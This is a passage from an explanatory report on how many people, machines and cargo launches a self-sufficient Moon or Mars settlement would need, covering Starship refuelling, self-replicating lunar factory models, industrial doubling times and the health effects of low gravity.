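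| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | Today's technology | Populations of industrial regions, and numbers of specialists |

Salotti's method is the most explicit. He lists activities such as farming, mining and raising children, and estimates how many hours each would take a person living alone. Sharing the work among *n* people reduces the hours each of them has to spend:

hours per person = hours needed alone ÷ *n*<sup>*a*</sup>

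The exponent *a* is larger for work that people can easily share. A person alone would spend 5,640 hours per Martian year making metal. With 110 people and an exponent of 0.6, each would spend only 336 hours. The settlement can survive if all the activities together take less time than people have.

Salotti's calculation contains a mistake. He allows ten hours in every 24 for sleep, meals and washing, which leaves 58% of the time, then removes a quarter for people who can't work much. That should leave about 44%, but he takes the quarter off the 42% spent resting and gets 31%. The hours in his tables give a minimum of about 93 people with the corrected share and about 250 with his 31%, so neither matches his figure of 110.

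Salotti's minimum rises to only about 1,600 people if industry and energy take ten times as many hours as he assumed. However, he also assumes that the settlers can produce solar cells and spacesuits without computers or robots, which he admits would be a serious technical challenge. He expects a modern society only after centuries. His estimate is best understood as the labour needed for a very simple way of life, if that is possible on Mars at all.

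According to Metzger and colleagues, O'Neill thought an orbital colony would need more than 10,000 people to do the manufacturing if it was to pay its way. His colony would sell energy to Earth, so his figure is weak evidence of how many people could manage without Earth. Starlust's *This U.S. startup has an ambitious plan to build a Martian city* reports that Cosmic Robotics expects its robots to make a city of around 10,000 self-sufficient. That forecast depends on how well the robots turn out to work.

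Musk plans to send up to 100,000 people to Mars at each good alignment of the planets for about 20 years, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Elon Musk reveals his most ambitious (and detailed) plan for Mars*. That is a plan for moving a million people, but it doesn't explain why the city needs that many. Handmer concludes that independence would take more than a million people, and expects output per person to rise by a few orders of magnitude. He points to Cuba, which has 11 million people and a mild climate but imports or recycles nearly all its advanced industrial goods. Cuba is imperfect evidence, because it can trade and its difficulties are partly political. Still, no one has shown that a much smaller country can make everything it uses.

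Stross reached his upper limit by adding up the people of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. For the lower limit, he considered how many specialists a society needs. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his guess that civil aviation alone may need half a million people. Even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, which requires teachers. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* later estimated that about 600 million people could supply a modern economy, counting 400 million in the United States and 200 million abroad who make its imports and supply those workers.

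Rising productivity could reconcile some of these figures. If a settlement using today's technology needs 100 million people, a 100-fold rise in productivity would reduce that to a million, and a 10,000-fold rise would reduce it to 10,000. But the number of specialists is harder to reduce this way. Suppose the work involves 2,000 specialities and each needs at least five people, so that someone can teach, someone can learn and an accident doesn't wipe out the skill. The settlement would then need 10,000 workers, even if most of them had little to do.

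### Fewer people, nearly as many machines

Full automation removes the limit on specialists. A single AI system could cover all 2,000 specialities, and its copies could do whichever work was needed that day. Metzger describes factory robots that practise a new task overnight and then pass on what they learn to other robots at once. The settlement would no longer need a minimum number of workers, only enough residents to avoid inbreeding.

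What matters then is how many *kinds* of machine the settlement needs, and how small each can be. Reducing demand doesn't shrink a machine indefinitely. In the NASA study, the smallest acid-processing plant that would still scale normally weighed about a tonne. The total is roughly

minimum equipment = kinds of machine × smallest practical mass × copies of each

If a settlement needs 5,000 kinds of machine, averaging two tonnes each at their smallest, and keeps two of each in case one fails, it needs 20,000 tonnes of equipment. That is 200 times the mass of NASA's factory, and it would be the same for a thousand people or a hundred thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has listed the machines a settlement would need and their smallest working sizes. The input-output tables behind Binder's growth rates can't be used to make that list, because they don't show how small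 a working plant can be.

The copies matter because one missing machine can stop many others. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a small robotic colony that could repair some faults itself but would be stranded by a severe failure of its power control, scheduler or main link to its manufacturing equipment.

Flexible machines could shorten the list. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s system at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand in which six computer-controlled machine tools, with about 500 interchangeable cutters, could make some 500 different parts. The system needed four people per shift and did work that would otherwise have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. AGI might extend this by redesigning products so that fewer machines could make them all. That gain would come from intelligence alone, and engineers could do most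 of the redesign work on Earth. But even a very flexible machine tool can't purify silicon, make medicine or produce the metal it cuts.

Robots could also build the industry before many people arrive. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that machines don't need an Earth-like place to live, so an industry without people could start more simply. It would still depend on Earth until it had gradually built up the capacity to make its own high-precision parts. Once people moved in, the industry would also have to meet needs that machines don't have.

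The largest of these is food. In 2019 Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida modelled how a million people on Mars could feed themselves. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking*, they based the city's growth on Musk's plan, with about 12 people landing first and more ships following whenever the planets' positions allowed. The study's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert, describes a diet of plants, insects, and cell-grown meat, fish and algae.

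*How to Feed a Mars Colony of 1 Million People* found that the colony could stop importing food within 100 years. By then it would have received nearly 54,000 cargo shipments and would have about 14,500 kilometres of farm tunnels, each about 3.6 metres wide. That is about 52 square metres of tunnel floor per person, which is plausible given that Lunar Palace 1 grew most of its crew's food on 30 square metres of crops per person.

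The hundred years largely follows from the model's assumption that the population grows to a million over a century, as Universe Today describes it. It doesn't measure how long farming on Mars would take to develop. Finishing the tunnels in that time means building an average of 400 metres a day. Robots might do it much faster, and Cannon and Britt suggest building farms more quickly as a way to import less food.

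An automated city of 10,000 would need only 145 kilometres of tunnels at the same rate. It would also need fewer lamps, but making them would take roughly the same kinds of machines. The efficient lamps in today's indoor farms are LEDs, which are semiconductors, so growing vegetables would depend on the purified gases, nearly perfect crystals and clean room needed to make them.

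## How much can be shipped to the Moon and Mars, and how often?

Until a settlement can make its own lamps, chips and medicines, it has to import them from Earth, along with the machines for making them. Most current plans rely on SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown. In November 2026 a Starship put satellites into orbit and returned to its launch tower, but SpaceX has not yet refuelled one in space. Without refuelling, Starship can't take heavy cargo to the Moon or Mars.

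### Why each tonne landed takes so many tonnes at launch

A rocket has to carry the propellant it will burn later, which is dead weight until then. The mass therefore grows exponentially with the change in speed the trip requires:

starting mass ÷ final mass = *e*<sup>change in speed ÷ exhaust speed</sup>

Starship's exhaust leaves at about 3.7 kilometres per second in a vacuum. To get from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface, the ship has to change speed by a total of about 6 kilometres per second: 3.2 to leave Earth orbit, 0.9 to enter orbit around the Moon and 1.9 to land. It therefore has to leave Earth orbit weighing *e*<sup>6/3.7</sup>, or about 5.1, times as much as it does when it lands. If the ship weighs 120 tonnes empty and carries 100 tonnes of cargo, landing those 220 tonnes means leaving Earth orbit at about 1,110 tonnes, of which 890 are propellant.

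The ship burns nearly all its propellant getting to orbit, so tankers have to bring up the 890 tonnes of propellant. If each tanker delivers 100 tonnes, that takes nine tanker flights, or ten launches including the cargo ship. A Starship weighs roughly 5,000 tonnes at lift-off, so about 50,000 tonnes leave the ground to put 100 tonnes of cargo on the Moon. Most of that is cheap propellant, and the tankers can fly again, so the number of launches matters more than the total mass launched.

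The cargo ship stays on the Moon in this example. Its 120 tonnes are mostly steel, which settlers could use for tanks and walls.

Landing cargo on Mars takes less propellant than landing it on the Moon, because the planet's thin air provides most of the braking. A cargo ship needs a change in velocity of about 3.8 kilometres per second to leave Earth orbit for Mars and 0.7 to land, which takes 520 tonnes of propellant, or six tanker loads. But landing on Mars is much less proven. The heaviest payload landed there so far is NASA's Perseverance rover, which weighs about one tonne.

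### How many tankers?

Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) traces refuelling in orbit to 1978, when a Soviet cargo craft carrying about a tonne of propellant and oxygen refuelled the Salyut 6 space station. Starship needs hundreds of tonnes of liquid methane and oxygen, both colder than −160°C. Nobody has pumped such cold liquids between two large spacecraft, and SpaceX has only moved a few tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside a single ship.

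Estimates of how many Starship flights one of NASA's planned Moon landings would need vary widely. *Direct Lunar Ascent Returns* (2025) quotes a SpaceX executive's estimate of "roughly 10-ish" tankers and a NASA manager's estimate of 15 to 17 Starship flights, and mentions calculations as high as 40. Werner (2026), in *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*, gives 22. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, says the number is still unknown and that the tankers would have to work in two orbits.

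Much of the disagreement could come from different assumptions about how much each tanker delivers. NASA's lander has to take off again with its crew, which raises the total speed change to about 9 kilometres per second. If the lander weighs 120 tonnes without propellant, it needs about 1,250 tonnes of propellant. That takes 9 tankers if each delivers 150 tonnes, 13 at 100 tonnes and 25 at 50 tonnes.

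The tankers also have to fly often, because the cold liquids slowly boil away. Suppose a depot in orbit loses 0.5% of its contents a day. The Journal of Space Commerce gives a pace of one delivery every six days for a landing. At that pace, with 100 tonnes per delivery, filling the lander takes 16 tankers, compared with 13 without boil-off. Starship has flown once every two months since May 2026. At that rate, the depot would never hold more than about 380 tonnes, however many tankers flew.

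### What has flown by the end of 2026

Starship made 11 test flights in the 30 months to October 2025, according to Live in the Future. Four more followed between May and November 2026, and they went much better than most of the early ones. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September. On the next flight, the ship spent 22.5 hours in space before the launch tower caught it with mechanical arms on 14 November. The booster came down in the sea after a fuel-system alarm, but the tower had caught boosters on three earlier flights, according to Cosmic Log's *SpaceX catches a Starship from orbit for the first time* (2026). SpaceX has therefore recovered both the ship and the booster, but not yet on the same flight.

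The two orbital flights each carried 26 Starlink satellites. If a satellite weighs about two tonnes, each flight carried around 50 tonnes, half of the 100 tonnes SpaceX wants a reusable Starship to lift.

| | Flown | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Starship | Two orbital flights with satellites; one ship caught after orbit | Routine reuse of ship and booster |
| Refuelling | Oxygen moved between tanks in one ship | Transfer between two ships, planned for 2026 |
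| NASA astronauts | Artemis II, a trip around the Moon without landing | Docking test in Earth orbit in mid-2027; up to two Moon landings in 2028 |
| China | Robotic landings on the Moon and Mars | Astronauts on the Moon by 2030 |
| Mars cargo | Scientific probes and rovers | A nuclear-powered NASA mission carrying instruments, December 2028 |

No one has sent cargo for a settlement to Mars in the late-2026 launch window. No Starship had left Earth orbit by mid-November. Two small NASA probes, launched in 2025, were due to leave for Mars in this window, but they are designed to study the planet from orbit.

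NASA's Moon dates depend heavily on the refuelling. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in July 2026 that SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for the transfer test and for an uncrewed landing. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that the lander for the uncrewed test will be lighter than the crewed version and need fewer tankers, so the first full refuelling could be for a mission with astronauts.

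NASA may use Blue Origin's smaller Blue Moon lander instead, but New Glenn, the rocket that would launch it, exploded on the launch pad in May. China's plan looks safer because it doesn't need refuelling. Its astronauts and their lander would launch on separate rockets and meet in lunar orbit. That is a sensible way to land a few people, but it delivers far less cargo than a refuelled Starship could.

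### One chance every 26 months

A practical flight to Mars has to leave when Mars will be in the right place on arrival. Earth moves about 0.986 degrees around the Sun each day, and Mars moves 0.524 degrees. Earth therefore gains 0.462 degrees a day, and the planets return to the same relative position when it has gained a full circle:

360 ÷ 0.462 ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months

The next launch window to Mars opens in late 2028 and the one after that in early 2031, so a ship that is two months late can be delayed by two years.

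The launch windows also slow learning. Suppose a new type of lander leaves for Mars in late 2028, takes seven months and crashes. Engineers then have about 19 months until the next window to find the fault and build a better version. That is plenty of time, but if they finish early, they still have to wait to launch it. At one version per window, the fifth would land in early 2038, a little over nine years after the first left.

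Starship's record suggests how long this could take. It first reached orbit on its 14th flight and first returned from orbit to the tower on its 15th, about three and a half years after the first launch. At one flight per window, 15 flights would take 30 years. Some of the early failures happened during launch, which engineers can practise on Earth at any time, so a Mars lander should need fewer attempts. But no test on Earth fully reproduces landing a 200-tonne ship in Martian air.

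SpaceX could send ten different landers to Mars in one launch window and learn from all of them. But the whole fleet would leave before the first ship arrived, because a window lasts weeks and the trip takes months. Engineers couldn't replace a weak landing leg on a ship already in flight, but they could send it new landing software, which is one place where a very fast AI engineer would help.

Five versions of a design could fly to the Moon within a year if each took two months to correct. Musk has promised a ship every ten days, which would allow faster learning, but if each landing takes ten launches, that schedule requires a Starship launch every day. If one tanker launched every six days, each landing would take about two months to prepare.

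### Tonnes per year in the 2030s

The amount a fleet can land is easy to estimate:

tonnes landed per year = launches per year ÷ launches per landing × cargo per landing

The table applies this to three cases for a typical year in the 2030s. Every case assumes the 120-tonne ship and the speeds given above, with all launches going to one destination and no losses from crashes or boil-off. The table counts only launches that serve the settlement and excludes those for Starship's satellite business.

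| | Slow | Fast | Industrial boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches per year | 50 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Payload to orbit, tonnes | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Launches per Moon landing | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| **Tonnes landed per year, Moon** | **170** | **3,000** | **50,000** |
| Launches per Mars landing | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| **Tonnes landed per year, Mars** | **250** | **4,300** | **75,000** |

The Mars figures are averages. In the fast case, about 90 ships would arrive together every 26 months with about 9,000 tonnes.

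The slow case is already ambitious by government standards. A NASA official's cargo estimates for the three phases of the Moon Base total 214 tonnes, or about 20 tonnes a year if delivered over a decade. The fast case has some precedent in SpaceX's Falcon 9, which made more than 160 flights in 2025. But Falcon 9 only reached that rate 15 years after its first flight, and 300 Starship launches a year for a settlement alone would be nearly twice as many. Without an AI-driven boom, a few hundred to a few thousand tonnes a year is a reasonable range for the 2030s, with the low end more likely in the first half of the decade.

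That is a lot for a base but not for a whole industry. Delivering a full set of machines to the Moon, at an illustrative minimum of 20,000 tonnes, would take about 120 years in the slow case, seven years in the fast case and five months in the boom. The slow case would work only if the first machines could make most of the others.

### What AI and better engines could change

AI-run factories could increase the number of ships and launches more than any other term in the formula. Going from 50 launches a year to 3,000 takes about six doublings. Binder calculates that a whole automated economy with ordinary building delays would double every 1.2 to 2.2 years, and at that rate six doublings would take 7 to 13 years. Rocket-making could grow faster than the whole economy because it is a small part of it and could take machines and materials from other industries.

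Launch pads would be a bigger problem than fuel. A Starship burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane per launch, so 3,000 launches a year would use 3.3 million tonnes, roughly a thousandth of the world's natural gas production. At one launch a week from each pad, that many launches would need 58 pads, all far from people's homes because of the noise.

Accidents would also interrupt launches. After the New Glenn explosion in May, Blue Origin found the cause and cleared the wreckage quickly, according to modemworld.me's *Space Sunday* (2026). Bad weather then delayed the rebuilding, and the company has put off the next flight until January 2027. Better AI might have found the cause sooner, but the rebuilding was the slow part. A large fleet with many pads could keep flying while one pad was out of use, unless the fault was in the rocket itself.

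Better engines would save propellant. A nuclear thermal rocket, which heats hydrogen in a reactor, has an exhaust speed of about 9 kilometres per second. It would cut the propellant needed to leave Earth orbit for Mars from 1.8 tonnes to about 0.5 tonnes per tonne sent. The reactor and the bulky hydrogen tanks would offset part of the saving.

Electric thrusters are even more efficient, with exhaust speeds around 25 kilometres per second, but they produce very little thrust, so they suit cargo that can travel slowly better than people. They also take a long time to test. GAO describes a planned wear test that requires running one NASA thruster for 23,000 hours, or more than two and a half years.

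Moderately faster ships would shorten the trip and widen the launch windows, leaving more time to correct a design between flights. Making the trip at any time would be much harder. Earth and Mars can be 400 million kilometres apart, and covering that distance in about six weeks means averaging 100 kilometres per second. The ship would have to gain that speed and then lose it, a total change of about 200 kilometres per second. With an exhaust speed of 25 kilometres per second, the mass ratio is *e*<sup>8</sup>, so each tonne that arrived would require about 3,000 tonnes at departure. Avoiding this would take engines with far faster exhaust and enormous power, such as fusion rockets, which nobody has built.

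## How fast could industry grow from a small start on the Moon or Mars?

Ships might land a few hundred to a few thousand tonnes a year in the 2030s, so a large settlement would have to make most of its own machines. It would use a *seed*, the first equipment shipped from Earth, to build more equipment. In the best-known model of this process, by Metzger and colleagues, 7.7 tonnes of machines on the Moon grow over six generations into an industry that needs nothing from Earth. Local production of computer chips would come last.

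### Six generations of lunar machines

The first set has a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It runs on 64 kilowatts, takes in 20 kilograms of lunar soil an hour and makes four kilograms of parts. People on Earth control the robots, with a delay of about 2.5 seconds.

This set is too limited to copy itself. Its refinery makes only crude alloys, so the second generation of machines weighs 2.5 times as much as the first for the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare this second generation to the technology of the 1700s. Equipment added to it later makes plastics and rubber. Third-generation machines are only 1.5 times as heavy as Earth-built ones, and from the fourth generation on they weigh the same. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in the third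 generation to 100% in the sixth.

Each generation of machines works for two years before most of it is retired, a cautious assumption because many would last longer. At full speed, 41 tonnes landed on the Moon from Earth grow into an industry of 40,000 tonnes with up to 100,000 robots. (A later summary by Metzger gives 100,000 tonnes, possibly a mix-up with the number of robots.) In a slower version, the machines run at half capacity on average, which leaves time for experiments and for slow robots to catch up. That version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth, but after about 20 years the industry has 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

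Halving the rate of production makes the final industry about 250 times smaller, because growth compounds. At the full rate, the industry grows from 7.7 tonnes to 40,000 in roughly 12 years, doubling a little over 12 times. Metzger and colleagues then suppose the industry triples every year. At that rate, it would use more energy than the United States within another 11 years.

The 156-tonne version is hard to believe as an independent industry. It would weigh less than one of the most advanced lithography machines on Earth, yet it is supposed to make its own chips along with everything else. Simpler chips would need smaller machines, but the model extrapolates the later generations from the first in too little detail to show that a chip factory would fit within that mass.

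### Printers, power and repairs

Growth in the model depends mainly on how quickly the machines can produce their own weight in parts. Each 3D printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, which Metzger and colleagues admit is a high estimate. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation of machines might need ten years to make the next one. They propose printing moulds and casting the parts instead, which they think could reach one kilogram an hour. But the refinery and the plastics plant in the first set together supply only about 4.2 kilograms an hour, so they would also have to double in size.

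*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recalculated what the first set could produce. It would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year on the published assumptions, but only 2.24 tonnes if the printers run at 0.1 kilograms an hour, the Sun powers them 40% of the time instead of 70%, and one part in five fails inspection. A second-generation set contains about 18 tonnes of parts other than electronics. The first set could make those parts in nine months on the published assumptions, or eight years on the harsher ones.

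The 70% figure for sunlight applies to the best heights near the lunar poles. At 40%, more typical of other places, the model's final industry is less than a tenth as large.

Better robots make less difference. If robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass landed from Earth has to rise from 41 tonnes to 83, or the whole process takes six to eight years longer. If they work three times as fast, about 12 tonnes are enough. The model requires only robots that learn by trial and error. AGI would far exceed that and replace the human operators on Earth. It could also design faster printers and furnaces, but someone would still have to build them and send them to the Moon.

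Metzger and colleagues leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators. Metzger later made what he called a "very crude" estimate of $17 billion to $60 billion for the machines, assuming that they cost as much per tonne as the Space Station. Adding a crewed outpost brought the total to less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the station's partner countries for several decades. The cost of a space station is weak evidence for the cost of a lunar refinery that nobody has developed. Dave Dietzler takes a more direct approach and tries to work out what cargoes a lunar seed would need, in a paper announced in the National Space Society's *New in the NSS Space Settlement Journal*.

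Metzger wanted the outpost mainly for repairs. He wrote that without people on site, his team's model might prove "far too simplistic". One broken robot could stop work until a replacement came from Earth, and the replacement might fail for the same unknown reason. AGI would weaken this objection, since the robots could find the fault themselves, but they would still need the replacement part. In an example from Turyshev, cutting diagnosis from eight hours to one shortens a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the part takes 30 days to arrive, the same improvement shortens the repair from 738 hours to 731.

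### What machines have done so far

No machine has yet made a metal part or a solar cell from lunar soil on the Moon. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil. The first set in the model would use up that much in 19 hours. In 2024, China's Chang'e-6 returned the first samples from the far side (Newsday, 2026), about two kilograms.

In the model, the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen for plastics and rubber would come from polar ice, which no lander has examined up close. China's Chang'e-7 mission would look for this ice with a rover and a small hopping craft, according to the Planetary Society's *Chang’e-7*. China called off the launch in August 2026, probably because of a typhoon, and now has to wait until at least 2027, according to Scientific American (2026). NASA's ice-hunting rover, VIPER, could also launch in 2027. A later Chinese mission is due to try making bricks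 from lunar soil around 2029, according to isstracker.pl's *Chinas Change-7 arrives at spaceport for lunar south pole exploration mission* (2026).

Turyshev calculates that to get 100 tonnes of water a year, machines would have to process 2,500 tonnes of ground if it is 5% ice, and 12,500 tonnes if it is 1%. Each kilogram of water would also take three times as much heat at 1% as at 5%.

The table separates what engineers have measured from what the models assume.

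| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Digging by a prototype | 778 kg of soil an hour | Measured in short runs on Earth |
| Oxygen made from Martian air | Up to 12 g an hour, a third of what one person needs | Measured on Mars |
| Oxygen and mixed metals from imitation lunar soil | No industrial rate yet | Shown in laboratories on Earth |
| Mass of the model's first set | 7.7 tonnes | Estimated, partly from prototypes tested in Hawaii |
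| Speed of its 3D printers | 0.5 kg an hour | Assumed |
| Extra weight of crude machines | 2.5 times, then 1.5 times | Assumed |
| All electronics made on the Moon | By the sixth generation | Set as a target |
| Equipment that wears out | About 5% a year | Assumed by Turyshev |

Newer work is generally more cautious. *Design and Optimization of a Self-Expanding Lunar Factory* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, simulates an 8.9-tonne factory that makes 85% of its new components from lunar materials. The factory triples its mass in five years, but it grows by a steady amount each year instead of compounding, because power and processing capacity are limited. Increasing annual supplies from 0.5 to 2.5 tonnes raised its total growth from 25 to 44 tonnes. It also raised the share of lunar-made components from 58% to 71%, probably because the imported parts relieved the bottlenecks.

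Turyshev describes a pilot plant that weighs 123 tonnes with its power supply, takes three years to reach full output, and then makes 100 tonnes of one family of products a year. That is 0.8 tonnes a year for each tonne of equipment. The Princeton factory adds about 0.4, and Metzger's first set produces 3.2. The three figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the eightfold range shows how little anyone knows about annual output per tonne of equipment, which matters most for how fast industry could grow.

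Turyshev thinks pilot plants are credible within 10 to 20 years, given steady investment, and that a broad industry able to renew itself would take further decades. He bases this on existing technology and space programmes, not on AGI. Robert Mueller, who co-wrote the six-generation model, has been working on more basic steps. Hilburger, Gelino and Mueller (2026), a paper given at an engineering conference in April, covers a vertical solar array and structures made from bulk lunar soil.

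### How imports limit growth

An industry that can't make everything has to wait for ships. If its industrial closure is *c*, each tonne of new equipment contains 1 − *c* tonnes of imported parts. With imports of *I* tonnes a year,

new equipment per year ≤ *I* ÷ (1 − *c*)

At 90% closure, 1,000 tonnes of imports a year allow at most 10,000 tonnes of new equipment a year. If the industry could otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 59% a year, doubling every 1.2 years, it would reach this limit at about 17,000 tonnes of equipment, because 59% of that is about 10,000 tonnes. After that, it would add 10,000 tonnes a year even if its robots improved.

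The table shows how long industry would take to grow from 100 tonnes to 10 million tonnes with 1,000 tonnes of imports a year, ignoring wear after the limit takes hold.

| Industrial closure | Most new equipment per year | Exponential growth ends at | Time to 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes | 17,000 tonnes | About 1,000 years |
| 99% | 100,000 tonnes | 170,000 tonnes | 111 years |
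| 99.9% | 1 million tonnes | 1.7 million tonnes | 25 years |
| 100% | No limit from imports | Does not end | 20 years |

Wear would eventually stop growth in the first two rows. If 5% of the equipment wears out each year, an industry of 200,000 tonnes needs 10,000 tonnes of new equipment a year just to stay the same size. At 90% closure, those replacements would use up all the new equipment, so the industry would stop growing. At 99% closure, it would stop at two million tonnes, so neither industry would reach ten million. In a smaller example from Turyshev, an industry that adds 1,000 tonnes a year never exceeds 19,900 tonnes.

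More ships would raise the limit. If they landed 50,000 tonnes a year, as they might in an AI-driven industrial boom, 99% closure would allow five million tonnes of new equipment a year. Exponential growth could then continue until the industry's equipment totalled about 8.5 million tonnes. The imported parts could also be very light, like computer chips. An industry that imported only a thousandth of its equipment by mass would grow nearly as fast as a fully independent one, but it would still be in trouble if the ships stopped.

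### Seventeen doublings

Suppose the industry can make everything. The time it needs is then

years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ starting mass)

Going from 100 tonnes to 10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. Turyshev allows 30 tonnes of equipment per resident, so 10 million tonnes would serve roughly 330,000 people.

| Doubling time | Years to 10 million tonnes | Years to 100 million tonnes |
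|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | 10 |
| 1.2 years | 20 | 24 |
| 5 years | 83 | 100 |

A target ten times as large adds only 3.3 doublings, or four years at 1.2 years per doubling, whereas slowing the doubling time from 1.2 years to five adds 63 years. The timeline therefore depends far more on how quickly the equipment can copy itself than on whether a settlement needs 10 tonnes of it per person or 100. Landing a seed of 1,000 tonnes instead of 100 also saves 3.3 doublings.

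The two shorter doubling times come from Binder's estimates for an automated economy on Earth, before consumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also says the number of robots could double within months. None of these estimates accounts for conditions on the Moon or Mars.

### What slows industry away from Earth

A few modest handicaps can lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to five. In the first row below, each tonne of equipment makes 0.64 tonnes of new equipment a year, and 5% of all equipment wears out each year. Each later row adds one handicap to those above it.

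| Handicap added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None; industry performs as on Earth | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Power is available 70% of the time | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| Machines are 1.5 times as heavy | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| One part in five fails inspection | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| 10% of equipment wears out each year | 0.14 | 5.0 years |

The first three handicaps use figures from models by Metzger's team and Turyshev, and the 10% is a guess. Nobody has measured any of them in a working lunar factory. By the last row, the industry has little margin left and would stop growing if wear reached 24% a year.

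Exports could have nearly the same effect. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes Justin Lewis-Weber's proposal for lunar factories that would copy themselves and also make solar power equipment for launch into Earth orbit. Under the conditions in the last row, an industry that exported half its output would take about 36 years to double. Homes and farms for the settlers would also use output that could otherwise become new machines.

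Power is probably the largest handicap on the Moon. Running the first 64-kilowatt set of machines through a two-week night would take about 23,000 kilowatt-hours. Batteries that store 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would weigh about 113 tonnes, or 15 times as much as the machines. It would be cheaper to let the machines sit idle at night or to send a nuclear reactor. Turyshev describes an earlier NASA reactor design that would provide 40 kilowatts and weigh just under six tonnes. The set would need two of these, which together would outweigh the machines. NASA and the US Department of Energy aim to develop a lunar reactor by 2030. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* proposes building fission reactors from lunar resources, which would also require finding and refining nuclear fuel there.

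Nights on Mars are about as long as on Earth, but sunlight is only 43% as strong as at Earth's distance from the Sun. A solar panel in space at Mars's distance would therefore take 2.3 times as long to generate the energy used to make it, and dust on the surface would lengthen that further. This is a serious handicap because even on Earth, solar power is the slowest part of Binder's all-electric economy to reproduce.

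Factories on Earth also benefit from the air, which supplies oxygen for engines and furnaces. In steelmaking, coal both heats the ore and removes its oxygen. Industry on the Moon would have to use electricity for most of this. Turyshev cites a model in which making a kilogram of liquid oxygen from lunar ilmenite takes 24.3 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an average American home uses in a day. In laboratory tests, molten salt at 950°C has separated imitation lunar soil into oxygen and a mixture of metals, but the mixture may need further refining to become a useful alloy.

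In a vacuum, machines can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and a surface at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre. The first set would need around 140 square metres of radiator at that temperature, and more in sunlight. At 327°C it would need only about nine square metres. Furnaces can therefore use small radiators, but computers and chip factories need large ones because they have to stay cool.

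Vacuum also makes ordinary lubricants evaporate, and lunar dust is sharp enough to grind down bearings and seals. Better seals and sealed motors would help, but only years of use in real dust would convincingly show how long they last.

### What the Moon and Mars make easier

Industry away from Earth would benefit from free land and having no neighbours to object to noise or smoke, and on the Moon it would also avoid rain, wind and rust. Free land would hardly shorten the time industry takes to double, because factories on Earth don't have to manufacture land either. Having no neighbours could save more time by removing disputes over where to build.

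Most machines could work outdoors without a pressurised building, and low gravity would allow lighter frames and foundations. Construction takes up nearly a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If lunar industry needed only half as much construction, it could make about a ninth more of everything else, and the five-year doubling time would fall to 4.2 years. Chip factories would still need buildings, and Metzger's team sets aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build dust-free laboratories.

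Sunlight is also stronger on the Moon, which has no clouds or air to weaken it. A panel that turned to follow the Sun would receive an average of about 680 watts per square metre over a full lunar day and night, roughly twice as much as in a sunny desert on Earth. For work that can stop during the two-week lunar night, such as melting soil or refining metal, solar power might be cheaper on the Moon than on Earth. A chemical plant that takes days to heat up and cool down would benefit much less.

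### Growing with help from Earth

The slowest case, 83 years, assumes a single delivery of 100 tonnes. At a doubling time of five years, those 100 tonnes would add only about 15 tonnes in the first year, far less than a small fleet of ships could land. If Earth's industry doubles faster, it makes sense to keep building machines on Earth and shipping them for as long as possible.

With a growth rate *g* and *I* tonnes of complete machines arriving every year,

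equipment after *t* years = (starting mass + *I* ÷ *g*) × *e*<sup>*gt*</sup> − *I* ÷ *g*

If local industry can copy everything and doubles every five years, landing 170 tonnes of machines a year cuts the time needed to reach 10 million tonnes from 83 years to 64. Landing 3,000 tonnes a year cuts it to 44 years, and landing 50,000 tonnes a year cuts it to 24. At that highest rate, ships would bring about 1.2 million tonnes of machines over the 24 years, and the settlement would have to make the rest.

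## Can people live and raise children there for generations?

Factories might double every year or two, but a human population can't grow that fast. Nobody knows whether people could have healthy children on the Moon or Mars. The longest continuous stay in weightlessness is 437 days. The Apollo crews spent at most about three days in lunar gravity, and people have experienced Martian gravity only for a few seconds at a time, in diving aircraft.

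### What weightlessness does to adults

Without enough exercise, a weightless astronaut's hips lose about 1–1.5% of their bone density a month, which would come to 14–22% over 437 days. Space Station crews exercise for about two hours a day, which greatly slows the loss, but the bone doesn't always grow back. Gabel and colleagues found in 2022 that 9 of 17 astronauts had not fully regained their shinbone density a year after landing.

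On six-month missions in the early years of the International Space Station, astronauts' calf muscles shrank by about 13% and lost about a third of their power, despite exercise. Body fluids also shift towards the head, and about 70% of astronauts on long missions develop some swelling at the back of the eye.

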